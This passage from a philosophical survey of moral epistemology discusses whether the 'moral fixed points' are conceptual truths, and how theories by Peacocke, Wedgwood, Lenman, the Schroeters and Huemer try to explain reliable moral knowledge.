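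The restriction to beings like us is also puzzling, because the concept *wrong* doesn't seem to include facts about human psychology. To answer this, the paper uses Kit Fine's distinction between a thing's *immediate* nature and its *mediate* nature, which also takes in the natures of the things involved. The set whose only member is Socrates has Socrates in it by its immediate nature. Since Socrates is by nature a man, the set has a man in it by its mediate nature. Similarly, the concept *wrong* applies only to what rational agents do. Rational agents act on intentions, and ordinary human beings, who are mortal and feel pain, are agents of this kind.

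This chain might show how the concept *wrong* comes to concern creatures like us. But it does not imply that killing such creatures for fun is wrong, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept that it does not establish any fixed point.

### Street's open concepts and Foot's hedgehogs

Sharon Street, a critic of moral realism, holds that if normative truths are independent of our attitudes, then our concepts alone don't limit what those truths could be. They don't rule out that survival is bad, that our children's lives are worthless, or that the fact that someone helped us is a reason to hurt them. Street thinks these claims are false, perhaps necessarily, but she holds that we can't learn this from "bare normative concepts".

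Decades earlier, Philippa Foot had argued against a similar idea, R. M. Hare's view that any principle could be a moral one if a person applied it universally and gave it overriding importance. Foot imagined someone who condemns looking at hedgehogs by the light of the moon. Without some background, such as that it disturbs the hedgehogs or that the person has sworn not to do it, it is hard to see what would make this a *moral* view, however consistently the person held it. Foot also pointed out that we can't apply words like "rude" and "just" to whatever behaviour we choose. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau present their view as extending this insight to "wrong".

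This is a large extension, because the hedgehog case suggests that moral claims must have some connection with things like harm or obligation, but does not show that any particular act has to count as wrong. A code that forbade hurting one's own clan but permitted killing outsiders for sport would omit a fixed point, yet it would still be about harm and loyalty. Most people would sooner call it an appalling morality than deny that it is a morality.

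Street and Foot may also both be right, since Street is talking about normative concepts in general, such as that of a reason. Perhaps the concept *morally wrong* has content that the concept of a reason lacks. We could then learn from understanding it that killing for sport is morally wrong, but not whether we have any reason to avoid it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau set aside the question of why we should follow morality rather than "schmorality", their name for a rival system without the fixed points.

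Defenders of this reply find some support in Street's own remark that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of its captive mother is wrong. They take this to be how one would react to the denial of a conceptual truth. Someone who shares Street's outlook could answer that the reaction shows how strongly we feel about babies.

### Coincidence and disagreement

If the fixed points are conceptual truths, non-naturalists have an answer to Field. We know that whatever is actual is possible, and nobody thinks this fact has to cause our belief in it. According to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, we know it because we understand *actual* and *possible* well enough and base the belief on that understanding, which links the belief to the truth reliably and not by accident. They explain our knowledge of the fixed points in the same way. This guarantees reliability, though only for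 a small set of claims. They don't say how understanding produces the link, and suggest that non-naturalists adopt whichever account of conceptual knowledge turns out to be best.

The guarantee is meant to defeat an evolutionary argument that Street and others have made. The argument first claims that, as far as our concepts go, any of an enormous number of incompatible moral systems could be true. Natural selection led us to accept a few of them because accepting them helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. If non-naturalism is true, only one system is correct, and our attitudes did not make it so. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to that one. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reject the first claim. They argue that every system that counts as a morality for beings like us includes the fixed points, so any morality we accepted would share at least those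 with the correct one.

They anticipate the reply that selection may also have led us to mistake these claims for conceptual truths. They find this implausible because beliefs about what is a conceptual truth are very abstract, and being right about them does little for anyone's chances of having children. We form such beliefs with the same general powers of reasoning we use for set theory and quantum physics.

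But selection could have this effect without acting on abstract beliefs. If it gave us a horror of killing members of our own group, the denial that such killing is wrong would bewilder us, and bewilderment is supposed to be one of the signs of a conceptual truth. People who reason excellently could apply their reasoning to a reaction that had nothing to do with concepts.

The answer to the argument from disagreement is similar. Disagreement casts doubt on a belief only if the people who disagree are competent to judge. Nearly everyone accepts the fixed points, and on this view anyone who rejects one has some conceptual deficiency, so fully competent people never disagree about them. As with Bealer's thinkers who draw a blank, the theory guarantees this result, so the result can't support the theory unless we can identify incompetence in some other way. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mention other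 signs, such as prejudice, ignorance of the facts and a limited imagination. Many bigots show these signs, but philosophers who reject all moral claims after long and careful thought don't.

### Whether error theorists misunderstand "wrong"

Error theorists agree with non-naturalists about what moral claims mean, but think the facts needed to make those claims true do not exist. They deny that killing for fun is wrong, though they may hate it as much as anyone does.

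Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have to say that error theorists are conceptually deficient, but they use the term broadly. A conceptually deficient person might lack a concept, grasp it poorly, be confused about it, or fail to acknowledge something it plainly implies. A sophisticated argument might mislead a clever person into this last failure.

Ingram (2015), in a reply also called *The Moral Fixed Points*, says this answers the complaint that the charge is uncharitable but doesn't show that the charge is true. Since error theorists and non-naturalists agree about the nature of moral thought, error theorists can't lack the concept or misunderstand it. They could only be missing one of its implications, and someone has to argue that they are.

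The 2014 paper hints at an argument when it criticises error theorists for rejecting very evident moral claims on the basis of controversial philosophical ones. Ingram replies that philosophers in other fields do this all the time, as when they deny that time is real or that people have free will. An error theorist can start from moral intuitions, look for a theory that vindicates them, revise it when it fails, and give up the intuitions only when every revision has failed. Ingram is sympathetic to non-naturalism and thinks the error theorist may well make a mistake in this process, but does not think the method itself is bad. The charge of deficiency is therefore unsupported, though it might still be true.

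In *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, Kyriacou (2017) tries to support it by appealing to character. Vices such as callousness or sadism may keep people from seeing that torturing children for fun is wrong. Kyriacou cites claims that psychopaths process words like "kill" much as they process "table", which might mean that they lack some moral concepts, but might also mean that they understand the words and feel nothing.

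Error theorists, by contrast, find the fixed points as intuitive as everyone else does, and Kyriacou doesn't accuse them of cruelty. They resist the fixed points on reflection, perhaps because they are too attached to a sparse picture of the world. Kyriacou suggests that they are only "meta-conceptually" deficient, meaning that they grasp the truth intuitively but don't acknowledge it.

This is a better position for a defender of intuition because it distinguishes what seems true to a person from what they believe, as Bealer does against Williamson's Peter and Stephen. Competence would ensure that the fixed points *seem* true, whatever a person goes on to believe. But taking this position means giving up the claim that error theorists have a deficient grasp of "wrong". It also doesn't settle the dispute, since error theorists can agree that the fixed points seem true to every competent person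 and still think that the appearance is misleading.

### If anything is wrong

Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, explain how error theorists could understand "wrong" perfectly. A Christian might think that a faith without the claim that God rewards benevolence would not be Christianity. The claim would then have framework status, but it wouldn't be a conceptual truth, because God's existence isn't one. At most it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept *wrong* may guarantee only that if anything is wrong, killing people for recreation is. Error theorists can accept this conditional, since they think nothing is wrong.

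Kyriacou complains that Ingram offers no other explanation of the four marks, but acknowledges that Evers and Streumer indicate how such an explanation could go. Error theorists can agree that the fixed points would be necessary if they were true, and that we could know them a priori if we could know them at all. They can say that the bewilderment arises because their theory is emotionally hard to accept.

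"Unmarried men are bachelors" is true without an "if" clause in front of it. Evers and Streumer say this is because being a bachelor requires only being an unmarried man, whereas an act can't be wrong unless wrongness exists. A defender of the fixed points could reply that wrongness, too, requires nothing more than acts like recreational killing.

This reply would create a serious problem for a realist. Evers and Streumer imagine an anti-moralist with a concept, *wrong-anti*, that guides action and blame just as *wrong* does for us. It is part of this concept that *stopping* people from killing for recreation is wrong-anti. If the content of a concept and an act's natural features are enough to make the act wrong, then stopping the killer really is wrong-anti, in just the way that the killing is wrong. Most non-naturalists would say that only *wrong* picks out a property that acts really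 have, but they can't say this if wrongness requires nothing beyond the concept and the act's natural features.

Tristram McPherson had earlier made a related point with an invented word. Suppose someone declares that "kat" refers to cats and that "all kats wear hats" is analytic. The declaration can't succeed, because many cats don't wear hats. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that nobody invents concepts by declaration, since concepts exist independently of us. But the example raises a difficulty for them too. Presumably no concept both applies to all cats and guarantees that they wear hats, because of what cats are like. If *wrong* is similar, whether our word expresses a concept with the fixed points built in depends on what wrongness is like, so fluency with the word would not settle it.

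The objection is weaker against the answer to Field. In answering Field's challenge, a non-naturalist may assume that some acts are wrong. If understanding "wrong" makes us reliable about *which* acts are wrong if any are, that could explain why our beliefs about recreational killing match the facts. But the anti-moralist could say the same about wrong-anti. The non-naturalist would then have to explain a new coincidence, that we happen to have the concept that picks out a real property.

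### Extending the view to knowledge and belief

Anyone who rejects the moral fixed points may have to reject similar claims about knowledge and rationality. Kyriacou, in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, lists several, including that knowledge entails truth and that it is irrational to believe something out of wishful thinking. These claims have the same four marks as the moral fixed points, and Kyriacou argues that we should accept or reject the two sets together.

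The main argument concerns whether knowledge entails truth. Many philosophers hold that one should assert only what one knows. If so, someone who asserts that knowledge does not entail truth presents themselves as knowing this. Intuitively, if they know it, it is true. But if it is true, their knowing it does not guarantee that it is true. Kyriacou concludes that the assertion defeats itself and that, necessarily, knowledge entails truth. Rephrasing the claim as "if anything is knowledge, knowledge entails truth", as Evers and Streumer do, is supposed not to help, because anyone who asserts this conditional presents themselves as knowing at least the conditional.

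The conclusion may be right, but the argument doesn't establish it. "It is raining and I don't know that it is" is also self-defeating to assert, yet it is often true. So a claim isn't false just because a person can't properly assert it.

The argument also doesn't carry over to morality. Kyriacou grants that denying the wrongness of torture is not self-defeating in this way, and that the argument works better for some epistemic claims than for others. The claim about wishful thinking is the most similar to the amusement principle, because it connects a psychological description with a verdict, but the argument from assertion doesn't support that claim. The argument supports a link between knowledge and truth, which many philosophers would count as part of the definition of knowledge anyway.

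### How much of morality the fixed points cover

Even if all ten fixed points are conceptual truths and anyone who understands them well can see that they are true, many moral questions remain open.

| Subject | What the fixed points settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | It is wrong to break one just for convenience when someone is relying on it | Whether to break one in order to help a person in need |
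| Helping strangers | There is some reason to help when it is easy and cheap | How much to sacrifice, and when helping is a duty |
| Killing | It is wrong for recreation, and wrong on a large scale for the sake of a mild desire | Killing one person to save five, euthanasia, war |
| Adding up harms | Other people's interests sometimes outweigh ours | Whether many small harms can outweigh one grave harm |
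| Animals | Nothing explicit | Whether their suffering counts, and for how much |

Most of the fixed points contain a phrase such as "just for convenience", "for pleasure" or "at very little expense", which rules out any weighty competing reason. This is largely why they are so hard to deny, but it also means that they don't apply in the cases people argue about. If I have promised to meet a friend and pass an injured stranger on the way, the fixed point about promises doesn't apply, because convenience is not my reason for being late. The one about helping implies that I have some reason to stop if stopping requires little sacrifice, but not how strong that reason is.

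Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave open how much more we could infer from the fixed points. Deduction will not add much. One consistent moral system might require us to minimise deaths, and another might forbid killing one innocent person to save others, yet both can include all ten fixed points. The fixed points and the plain facts of the trolley case therefore don't imply an answer to it, since otherwise one of the systems would be inconsistent.

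We might instead look for the principle that best explains the fixed points and apply it to other cases. The paper mentions one that could underlie several of them, namely that it is wrong to harm other rational agents merely for the pleasure it gives. As worded, this principle excludes most animals. A principle against causing any creature pain for pleasure would explain equally well why torturing people is wrong, and it would also protect animals. We would have to choose between the two principles on other grounds, such as simplicity or further intuitions about animals, which the guarantee does not cover.

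The fixed points are more useful for correcting mistakes. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest using them to examine beliefs that upbringing or evolution may have distorted. A society that burdens people only because of their skin colour violates one of the fixed points, and its members could realise this by reflection. But defenders of such arrangements have usually offered some other reason, such as that the people burdened are less intelligent. Showing that this is false requires evidence as well as an understanding of "wrong".

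### Essences of acts as well as concepts

A decade later, in *The Moral Universe* (2024), Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau placed the fixed points in a different theoretical framework. They describe them as necessary moral truisms and add new examples, such as that parents must protect their children from lethal danger. They also defend an "essentialist thesis", according to which the moral status of certain kinds of act is part of what those acts are. On this view, being wrong is part of the nature of recreational killing.

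In 2014, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau had thought it simpler to explain why acts are wrong without appealing to the property of wrongness. Suppose a senior colleague humiliates a junior one at a party for pleasure. They said that the act is wrong partly because a standard forbids it, and that the standard is a fixed point. They thought the essence of the concept *wrong* already ensures that such acts are wrong, so they saw no need for a further explanation.

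*The Moral Universe* uses both kinds of essence. Bengson and colleagues hold that actions, moral properties and moral concepts all have normative essences. They say the moral truths in question satisfy plausible conceptions both of conceptual truth and of real definition, which states what a thing itself is. In *The Source of Normativity*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2023) also appeal to essences to say what normativity ultimately rests on, and in *Moral Stance-Independence*, Cuneo uses them to argue that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

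The change helps with some earlier objections. Rosen's case for merely normative necessity depends on the claim that the natures of cruelty and wrongness leave their connection open, which the essentialist thesis denies. The thesis also gives non-naturalists a reply to the anti-moralist. They can argue that being wrong is part of the nature of recreational killing, whereas being wrong-anti is not part of the nature of stopping it. The anti-moralist will say the reverse, so non-naturalists still need to explain how we can tell who is right.

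Bengson and colleagues also propose a general principle that could apply beyond the truisms. They claim that people and their well-being have a worth that our actions can befit or fail to befit, and that this helps to explain what morality requires. Applying the principle to the trolley case requires knowing whether killing one person to save five befits the worth of everyone involved. People who disagree about the case will probably disagree about that too.

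Bengson and colleagues leave most questions about moral knowledge to a separate book, *Grasping Morality*, but critics have already begun to ask them. The programme of Harvard University's October 2025 workshop, *Exploring The Moral Universe*, included a talk by Sarah McGrath on the epistemology of the fixed points and one by Matt Bedke titled "Moral Essence: A God of the Gaps?" People use "God of the gaps" for explanations that merely fill a gap in our understanding.

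Appealing to the essences of acts makes the epistemological question harder in one respect. If the concept *wrong* alone makes a fixed point true, it is easy to see why grasping the concept could be enough to know it. But if the nature of the act makes it true, grasping the concept is enough only if the concept reflects that nature. The concept of a quadrilateral reflects what quadrilaterals are, but the concept of water does not reflect water's chemical nature, even though it has always referred to H₂O.

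## Explaining moral knowledge by what fixes the reference of moral concepts

"Water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry, because something about how people used the word connected it with the liquid in their lakes. If there is such a property as wrongness, something about how we use "wrong" presumably connects the word with it. If whatever makes that connection also leads us to judge that cruelty is wrong, the judgement might be true because of the connection and not by luck. Christopher Peacocke, Ralph Wedgwood, and Laura and François Schroeter have developed theories of roughly this kind. On each theory, how people think with a concept helps to fix what it refers to, in a way that makes some of that thinking correct.

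### How the rules for "and" fix its reference

Suppose someone uses an unfamiliar symbol, •, by the same rules as "and". We can find out what it stands for by asking what would make the inferences preserve truth. Inferring "*p* • *q*" from *p* and *q* together preserves truth only if "*p* • *q*" is true when both are true. Inferring *p* or *q* from "*p* • *q*" preserves truth only if "*p* • *q*" is false whenever either is false. These requirements settle its truth value for all four combinations of truth and falsehood, and only "and" satisfies them. The rules for "tonk" fail the same test because, when *p* is true and *q* is false, one rule requires "*p* tonk *q*" to be true and the other requires it to be false.

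Peacocke's general idea is that having a concept involves certain practices, and the concept refers to whatever makes those practices correct. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, illustrates this with a concept that people apply to green things and use to infer that those things are coloured. The property of being green would make the applications true and the inferences truth-preserving, so it is a plausible candidate for what the concept refers to.

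"And" is an unusually easy case because its rules settle every combination of truth values, and we can use a truth table to show that something fits those rules. It isn't obvious that the rules for "wrong" settle every case, or that we can show that anything fits them.

### Peacocke's moderate rationalism

In *The Realm of Reason* (2004), Peacocke asks what entitles people to move from one mental state to another, as when they judge that the street is wet because it looks wet. Neta, in a review also called *The Realm of Reason*, sets out Peacocke's answer as three theses. First, part of what entitles someone to such a step is that it tends to lead to true judgements, in a way distinctive of rational steps. Second, the nature of the states and contents involved explains why the step tends to lead to true judgements in this way. Third, all entitlement is fundamentally a priori. Experience may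 entitle me to judge that the street is wet, but I could know a priori that this sort of experience entitles me to this sort of judgement.

The second thesis matters most for moral knowledge. Peacocke places it between two views that he rejects. Faculty rationalists hold that a special faculty puts us in contact with a priori truths, which he finds mysterious. Minimalists hold that the identity of a concept is explanation enough. On their view, certain ways of coming to believe a law of logic count as ways of knowing it simply because of what the concepts *if* and *true* are. Peacocke thinks the explanation may begin there, but that this leaves open *why* those ways of forming the belief yield knowledge.

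Peacocke uses the theory of reference to connect having a concept with reasoning soundly. A person who infers *p* from "*p* and *q*" is doing what having the concept of conjunction requires, and that concept refers to the truth-function that makes the inference valid. In a passage that *Apriority* quotes, Peacocke says that when what makes a content true also guarantees that a method for reaching it is sound, "it is hard to see what more could be required for knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral a priorism objects that this relies on reliabilism, which is controversial. Peacocke thinks his account requires much more than reliability. A non-naturalist who only wants to answer Field can set this dispute aside, because Field's challenge is about reliability.

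Peacocke applied the view to morality in the book and in a paper of the same year, "Moral Rationalism". Whether the view covers the amusement principle depends on what having the concept *wrong* involves. If having the concept involves only inferences such as the one from "this is wrong" to "this merits moral disapproval", as Boghossian thinks, the guarantee covers those inferences but not principles about cruelty.

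Suppose instead that the concept has a verdict built in, like wrong-plus, so that having it also involves applying it to any act of inflicting extreme pain for amusement. The concept must then refer to a property that all such acts have, and that only acts meriting disapproval have. If such a property exists, the amusement principle is true and everyone who has the concept is disposed to believe it, which would be the guarantee that non-naturalists want.

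As with wrong-plus, though, both rules can be correct only if inflicting pain for amusement merits disapproval. To check them, we have to answer almost the same moral question we started with, whereas we can check the rules for "and" with a truth table.

People don't have to know that their rules fit together to refer to something with them. Children, for example, refer to green things without a theory of reference. So Peacocke's theory is not circular as an account of reference. But like the theory of the moral fixed points, it doesn't explain why we happen to have a concept whose rules match the moral facts.

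Even when the rules fit, they don't determine which property "wrong" refers to. Take the property of being an act of inflicting pain for amusement. All such acts have it and, if they merit disapproval, only acts that merit disapproval have it. If "wrong" referred to this property, the amusement principle would still be true, but the property is descriptive, so a non-naturalist needs some further reason to prefer another candidate.

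Roca-Royes, in *Modal epistemology, modal concepts, and the Integration Challenge*, finds a similar problem in Peacocke's account of how we know what is possible. On that account, having the concept of possibility involves implicitly knowing certain principles, for example that nothing could lack the fundamental kind it belongs to. These principles also determine what is possible, so anyone who reasons from them reaches the truth. Roca-Royes objects that this moves the puzzle to our knowledge of the principles. Peacocke suggests that we could come to know them explicitly by collecting claims about possibility that we already know and asking what best explains them. But people with false principles built into their concept could do the same, and they would spell out their own assumptions while learning nothing about what is possible. If someone's principles were instead true by luck, that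 person would have true beliefs without knowledge.

People who grew up with a concept of wrong that exempted cruelty to foreigners could collect their verdicts, find the rule behind them, and report it confidently. Peacocke might say that no concept has such a rule, because no property would make it correct, but these people could not discover that by consulting the rule.

### Wedgwood: "ought" as a step towards intention

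According to the abstract of Wedgwood's *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), a moral term's role in practical reasoning is enough to give it its meaning and to determine which property or relation, if any, it stands for. This account does not require verdicts about particular kinds of act.

His main example is the concept of one action being, all things considered, a better thing for me to do than another. He thinks a single basic rule governs it. If I accept that going to the dentist is a better thing for me to do this afternoon than going to the cinema, I am committed to intending to go to the dentist rather than the cinema, if I do either. "Committed" means that if my belief is rational, so is the intention. To have the concept is to be disposed to follow this rule without needing further justification.

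Intentions are neither true nor false, so Wedgwood can't say that "better" refers to whatever makes this step preserve truth. He relies instead on correctness, which he thinks applies to intentions as well as beliefs. As Sinclair explains, Wedgwood looks for the reference that makes the rule valid and complete. The rule is valid if, necessarily, whenever the belief is correct, the intention is the uniquely correct one. It is complete if the intention is correct only when the belief is. So one action is better than another, in the relevant sense, exactly when it would be correct to prefer the first and a mistake to prefer the second.

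Wedgwood's *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) treats "ought" the same way. If I believe that I ought to do something, I am rationally committed to making it part of my ideal plan, so "ought" refers to whatever makes it correct to plan that way.

This gives us a guarantee about the formal use of "ought". If I ought not to hurt people for amusement, then it is correct for me to plan not to. But it does not tell us whether I ought not to, because the rule covers what to do after reaching a verdict, not how to reach one. Werner (2020), in *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought*, illustrates the omission with a character called Anya, who has a concept, O\*. Whenever she is rational and judges that she O\* to do something, she intends to do it. But she decides what she O\* to do by working out what would cause the most pain to bunnies. Her concept passes Wedgwood's test, so on his theory it refers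 to what she ought to do. Werner takes this to show that the theory also needs an input condition, a disposition to apply the concept in appropriate circumstances.

A realist may prefer to leave the input condition out. If competence required having roughly the right views about pain, Anya would be talking about something else. Without that requirement, she can share our concept and be wrong about what she ought to do, and we can tell her so. But she can then also have the concept while being unreliable about nearly everything.

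Even the link between "ought" judgements and intention may be looser than Wedgwood supposes. He holds that anyone who makes judgements about what they ought to do has a general disposition to intend accordingly. McPherson, in *Unnatural Normativity?*, imagines Hera, who fully understands "ought" but wants to be irrational in this respect and trains herself out of the disposition. She still seems able to judge, correctly, that she is less rational than she ought to be.

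### Reference without sensitivity

Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, argue that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". In a passage that Sinclair quotes, they point out that someone could master his rule without showing any sign of treating the concept as answerable to a normative property. We normally expect someone who refers to a property to be at least somewhat sensitive to where it is present, but someone who follows Wedgwood's rule only has to be sensitive to their own beliefs when they form intentions.

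Wedgwood answers that independent arguments show that moral concepts refer to real properties, and the rule only has to determine which ones. Sinclair replies with a dilemma. If the rule alone determines what a moral concept refers to, we have no reason to think the concept refers to a real property. The comparison with "and" doesn't help, because few people think that "and" names a feature of the world as "green" does. If something besides the rule also helps determine the reference, two people could master the same rule but refer to different things, or one of them could refer to nothing. Sinclair finds this implausible. He concludes that moral concepts express motivating attitudes and do not refer to robust properties.

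The second half of the dilemma is not decisive. Wedgwood can say that anyone who follows the rule refers to whatever makes preferences correct, and that this is the same for everyone. The facts about correctness help fix the reference, but they cannot make it vary from person to person.

This reply shows where the theory assumes normative facts. The thinker's inferences alone determine which truth-function "and" refers to, but the thinker's rule for "better" picks out a relation only given facts about which preferences are correct. That is legitimate, since the reference of "water" also depends on what is in the lakes. But we can investigate lakes without relying on our understanding of the word "water". Wedgwood still has to explain how people who refer to what makes preferences correct can tell which preferences are correct.

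### From rational dispositions to reliable intuitions

He tries to do so with a second thesis, that "the intentional is normative". Roughly, we can't say what it is to have a thought or an attitude without mentioning standards of rationality and correctness. McPherson describes the argument in some detail, as does Lenman, another critic of the book.

1. A person's dispositions, perhaps along with those of their community, determine which concepts and attitudes the person has.
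2. Having a concept is an ability, and irrational habits are not part of an ability. So only the rational dispositions matter.
3. Anyone capable of an attitude such as preference or admiration is therefore disposed, to some extent, to have it when it is rational.
4. Such a disposition responds to features of the person's other mental states that make the attitude likely to be correct.
5. Normative intuitions come from exercising these dispositions or from simulating them, as when we imagine a situation and notice what we would want or admire.

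On this account, when I imagine hurting someone for amusement and recoil, the recoil draws on my capacity for preference, which is essentially disposed to get things right. My intuition that I ought not to do it is therefore tied to the truth, though only weakly. In *How we know what ought to be*, Wedgwood (2006) allows that intuitions are fallible and says it is rational both to rely on them and to correct them by moving towards reflective equilibrium, in which our principles and our verdicts about cases support one another.

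This goes well beyond the rule for "ought", because the verdicts about cruelty now come from the attitudes themselves. Yet it guarantees little. Wedgwood grants that other dispositions can mask a rational one, much as packing material stops a fragile vase from breaking. McPherson imagines Aphrodite, who has the right disposition for using "or" but uses the word almost as other people use "and", because her other dispositions always interfere. Wedgwood has to say that she has the concept *or*, which McPherson finds hard to believe. But if Wedgwood is right about her, people could also have a rational disposition to recoil from cruelty that never affected what they felt, and all their actual intuitions about cruelty could be false.

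### Lenman's Uggles

Lenman (2010), in *Uggles and Muggles*, imagines a planet of such people, but with no sign of any hidden disposition. Two species live on Ug. Huggles are simple creatures that feel pain but have no language. Uggles have language and reason well about facts and about means to their ends, but they love hurting Huggles more than anything else, and they get nothing else out of it. They admire inventive torturers and tell one another that they ought to hit harder because it will hurt more, and they keep these convictions even after the most searching reflection.

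An Uggle philosopher, Ralph Ugwood, writes a book called *The Nature of Normativity*. He notices that he admires a colleague who keeps devising new ways to torment Huggles. He reasons that anyone capable of admiration is essentially disposed to admire rationally, so his admiration is a reliable sign that the colleague is admirable. Ugwood reasons as Wedgwood does, but his conclusion is false.

Lenman considers what Wedgwood could say about the concepts that Uggles use. If Uggles have their own concept of the admirable, it lacks the authority to guide choice that a normative concept is supposed to have, since we see no reason to admire what falls under it. If they have our concept and misapply it, we can make sense of the idea that they disagree with us, which Lenman counts as an advantage. But then the dispositions they exercise in using the concept do not respond to what is really admirable,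 so someone can have the concept without having reliable intuitions.

Wedgwood's theory allows him to reply that Uggles do have a rational disposition to recoil from cruelty, but that sadism masks it. Lenman stipulates that nothing unusual is going on by Uggle standards and that reflection changes nothing, but a mask might be universal and permanent. However, if a disposition towards the truth can stay masked through a lifetime of stable and careful reflection, Ugwood can equally say that ours is masked.

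Another possible reply is that Uggles are impossible, because a creature that never recoiled from cruelty would not have attitudes we could recognise as preference or admiration. This reply has some force in the case of belief, since we would have no grounds for crediting a creature with beliefs if it drew no sensible conclusions from anything. Lenman agrees that there are limits of this kind but thinks they leave plenty of room for terrible values. We understand Uggles well enough to know what they want, predict what they will do, and translate their books. Anyone who wants to rule them out needs a reason beyond their being wrong about cruelty.

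Finally, Wedgwood could reply that the tie is supposed to be weak. Uggles may be reliable about many normative matters, such as whether to take the means to one's ends, and still be hopeless about Huggles. This reply is consistent, but it gives up on the amusement principle, since whatever is guaranteed to us would also be guaranteed to Uggles.

Wedgwood also compares intuition with perception. He argues that we could not act without some beliefs about our surroundings, so it would be unreasonable not to let us trust some way of forming them. He admits that this argument does not favour the senses over reading tea leaves. A similar argument about values would license Uggles to trust their intuitions as much as it licenses us to trust ours.

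Lenman concludes that normative language, both the Uggles' and ours, expresses the speaker's passions, and that we need no normative properties to make sense of it. Non-naturalists can resist this conclusion by saying that the Uggles are mistaken about a real property, as Lenman's own description of them rather suggests. But non-naturalists who say this can't also say that having normative concepts and attitudes is enough to explain why *we* are not mistaken.

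### Reference and ideal verdicts

The Schroeters' own theory, set out in 2014, restores the role of verdicts in fixing reference. As Werner presents it, a normative word refers to what its users would take it to refer to if they refined their understanding by their own methods of reflection and had no relevant ignorance left. For example, someone might call a glass of XYZ "water" but would take it back on learning what it was, so the word never applied to XYZ. Reference must match the verdict the person would reach when fully informed, whatever they say now.

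The Schroeters apply the principle to whole traditions rather than isolated thinkers. When I use "wrong", I take myself to be using the same concept as my parents, my opponents and people who wrote centuries ago. My ideal verdict has to make sense of how all of us use the word, so I cannot decide that everyone but me has been hopelessly confused about what wrongness is. Individual uses of the word then get their reference from the tradition.

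This theory comes closest of the three to guaranteeing the amusement principle. Suppose that fully informed members of our tradition would, on reflection, all judge that hurting people for amusement is wrong. "Wrong" must then refer to a property that such acts have, so the principle is true. Our readiness to condemn cruelty helps to make "wrong" apply to cruelty. Bealer did not want to give this kind of explanation for the multigon. The guarantee covers our present intuitions only to the extent that they resemble those we would have if we were fully informed and had reflected.

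The principle is easiest to combine with naturalism, and Werner puts Jackson and Pettit's naturalist theory in the same family. If wrongness is a natural property, a person who knows all the natural facts is not ignorant of anything relevant, and their verdicts can determine which of the many natural properties "wrong" refers to. The idealisation needs no moral information, so it does not assume the facts it is supposed to help us reach. It is also no coincidence that our considered verdicts fit the property, because they determine which property the word refers to. If wrongness is not a natural property, a person could know every natural fact and still be ignorant or mistaken about it, and Werner develops this into a dilemma for non-naturalists.

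Letting verdicts fix reference also creates a problem for naturalists. Uggles have their own tradition, which has had no contact with ours, and they keep their convictions after reflection. By the same principle, their word "admirable" refers to something that skilful torturers have. When Ugwood calls his colleague admirable and we deny it, both claims are true, because we mean different things by the word. Sinclair describes a similar case, in which a person and their exact duplicate on another planet apply "right" in response to different properties. It seems obvious to him that the two can disagree about what is right, and most people would say the same about us and the Uggles. Wedgwood's rule allows for this disagreement, since Uggles plan by what they think they ought to do just as we do, but only because the rule doesn't mention cruelty.

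## Whether the concepts we grasp are the ones with authority

On the Schroeters' theory, our considered verdicts settle what "wrong" refers to, and the same would hold for the Uggles. Michael Huemer reaches a similar result because he thinks there are so many properties that any good enough concept is bound to match one. On either theory, we could have reliably true beliefs about what we call "wrong" and still wonder whether we have to care about it.

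### Grasping a universal

A universal is something that many things can have in common, such as yellowness. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Huemer holds that a priori knowledge is knowledge of the properties of universals and the relations between them, and that we grasp universals by having concepts. Someone who has the concept of yellow understands, at least partly, what yellow is. The grasp may be better or worse. Hill (2014), in *Synthetic Reductionism in Moral Philosophy*, quotes Huemer's three requirements for an adequate one:

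- The concept is consistent. The concept of a round square is not, and neither, less obviously, is the concept of the largest prime number.
- The concept is clear. Someone who has read a little about chaos theory and thinks chaos is much like randomness has a confused concept of chaos.
- The concept is determinate. Someone who hears about the RU-486 pill and can't say whether taking it counts as abortion hasn't settled what "abortion" applies to.

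Huemer says that a concept with these features cannot fail to refer, because universals are plentiful and exist necessarily. He adds that an adequate grasp of a universal never causes a false intuition about it. People's false intuitions have other causes, such as bias or confusion. An intuition that comes *only* from adequate understanding is therefore true.

This seems to cover synthetic truths. In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of the same book, Huemer asks how we know that nothing can be entirely red and entirely green. The fact that we have never seen such a thing doesn't explain it, because we have never seen a green object a million miles long either, yet we can easily imagine seeing one. And if we learned that most of our colour experiences had been hallucinations, we still wouldn't wonder whether red things might also be green. Some empiricists say that the claim is true by definition,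 but nobody has produced definitions of "red" and "green" from which it follows. Defining the colours by wavelengths of light would imply that people 300 years ago didn't understand the words.

On Huemer's theory, redness and greenness exclude each other, and a person who grasps both can see that they do. Basic moral principles would work the same way. The amusement principle, for example, is about a relation between two universals, wrongness and the infliction of extreme pain for amusement. Huemer's account isn't limited to property identities, as Bealer's completeness clause was. It also answers Field without requiring wrongness to cause anything, since a person can grasp a universal without being causally affected by it.

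We still have to tell which intuitions come only from adequate understanding. Huemer thinks introspection shows that we sometimes understand our concepts, but it is less clear that introspection could rule out the influence of upbringing on a particular intuition.

### Adequate concepts by luck

Hill argues that a person could have an adequate grasp by accident. He imagines a designer who feeds a machine every proposition about what goodness is and which things are good. The machine marks each one true or false at random and, by luck, gets them all right. The designer then builds the results into a robot's beliefs. The robot can tell goodness from every other property and is never unsure whether something is good. Its grasp of goodness meets all three requirements, but if it learned where its convictions came from, it would not be justified in trusting them. Hill thinks we are in much the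 same position if goodness did not influence how our own convictions evolved.

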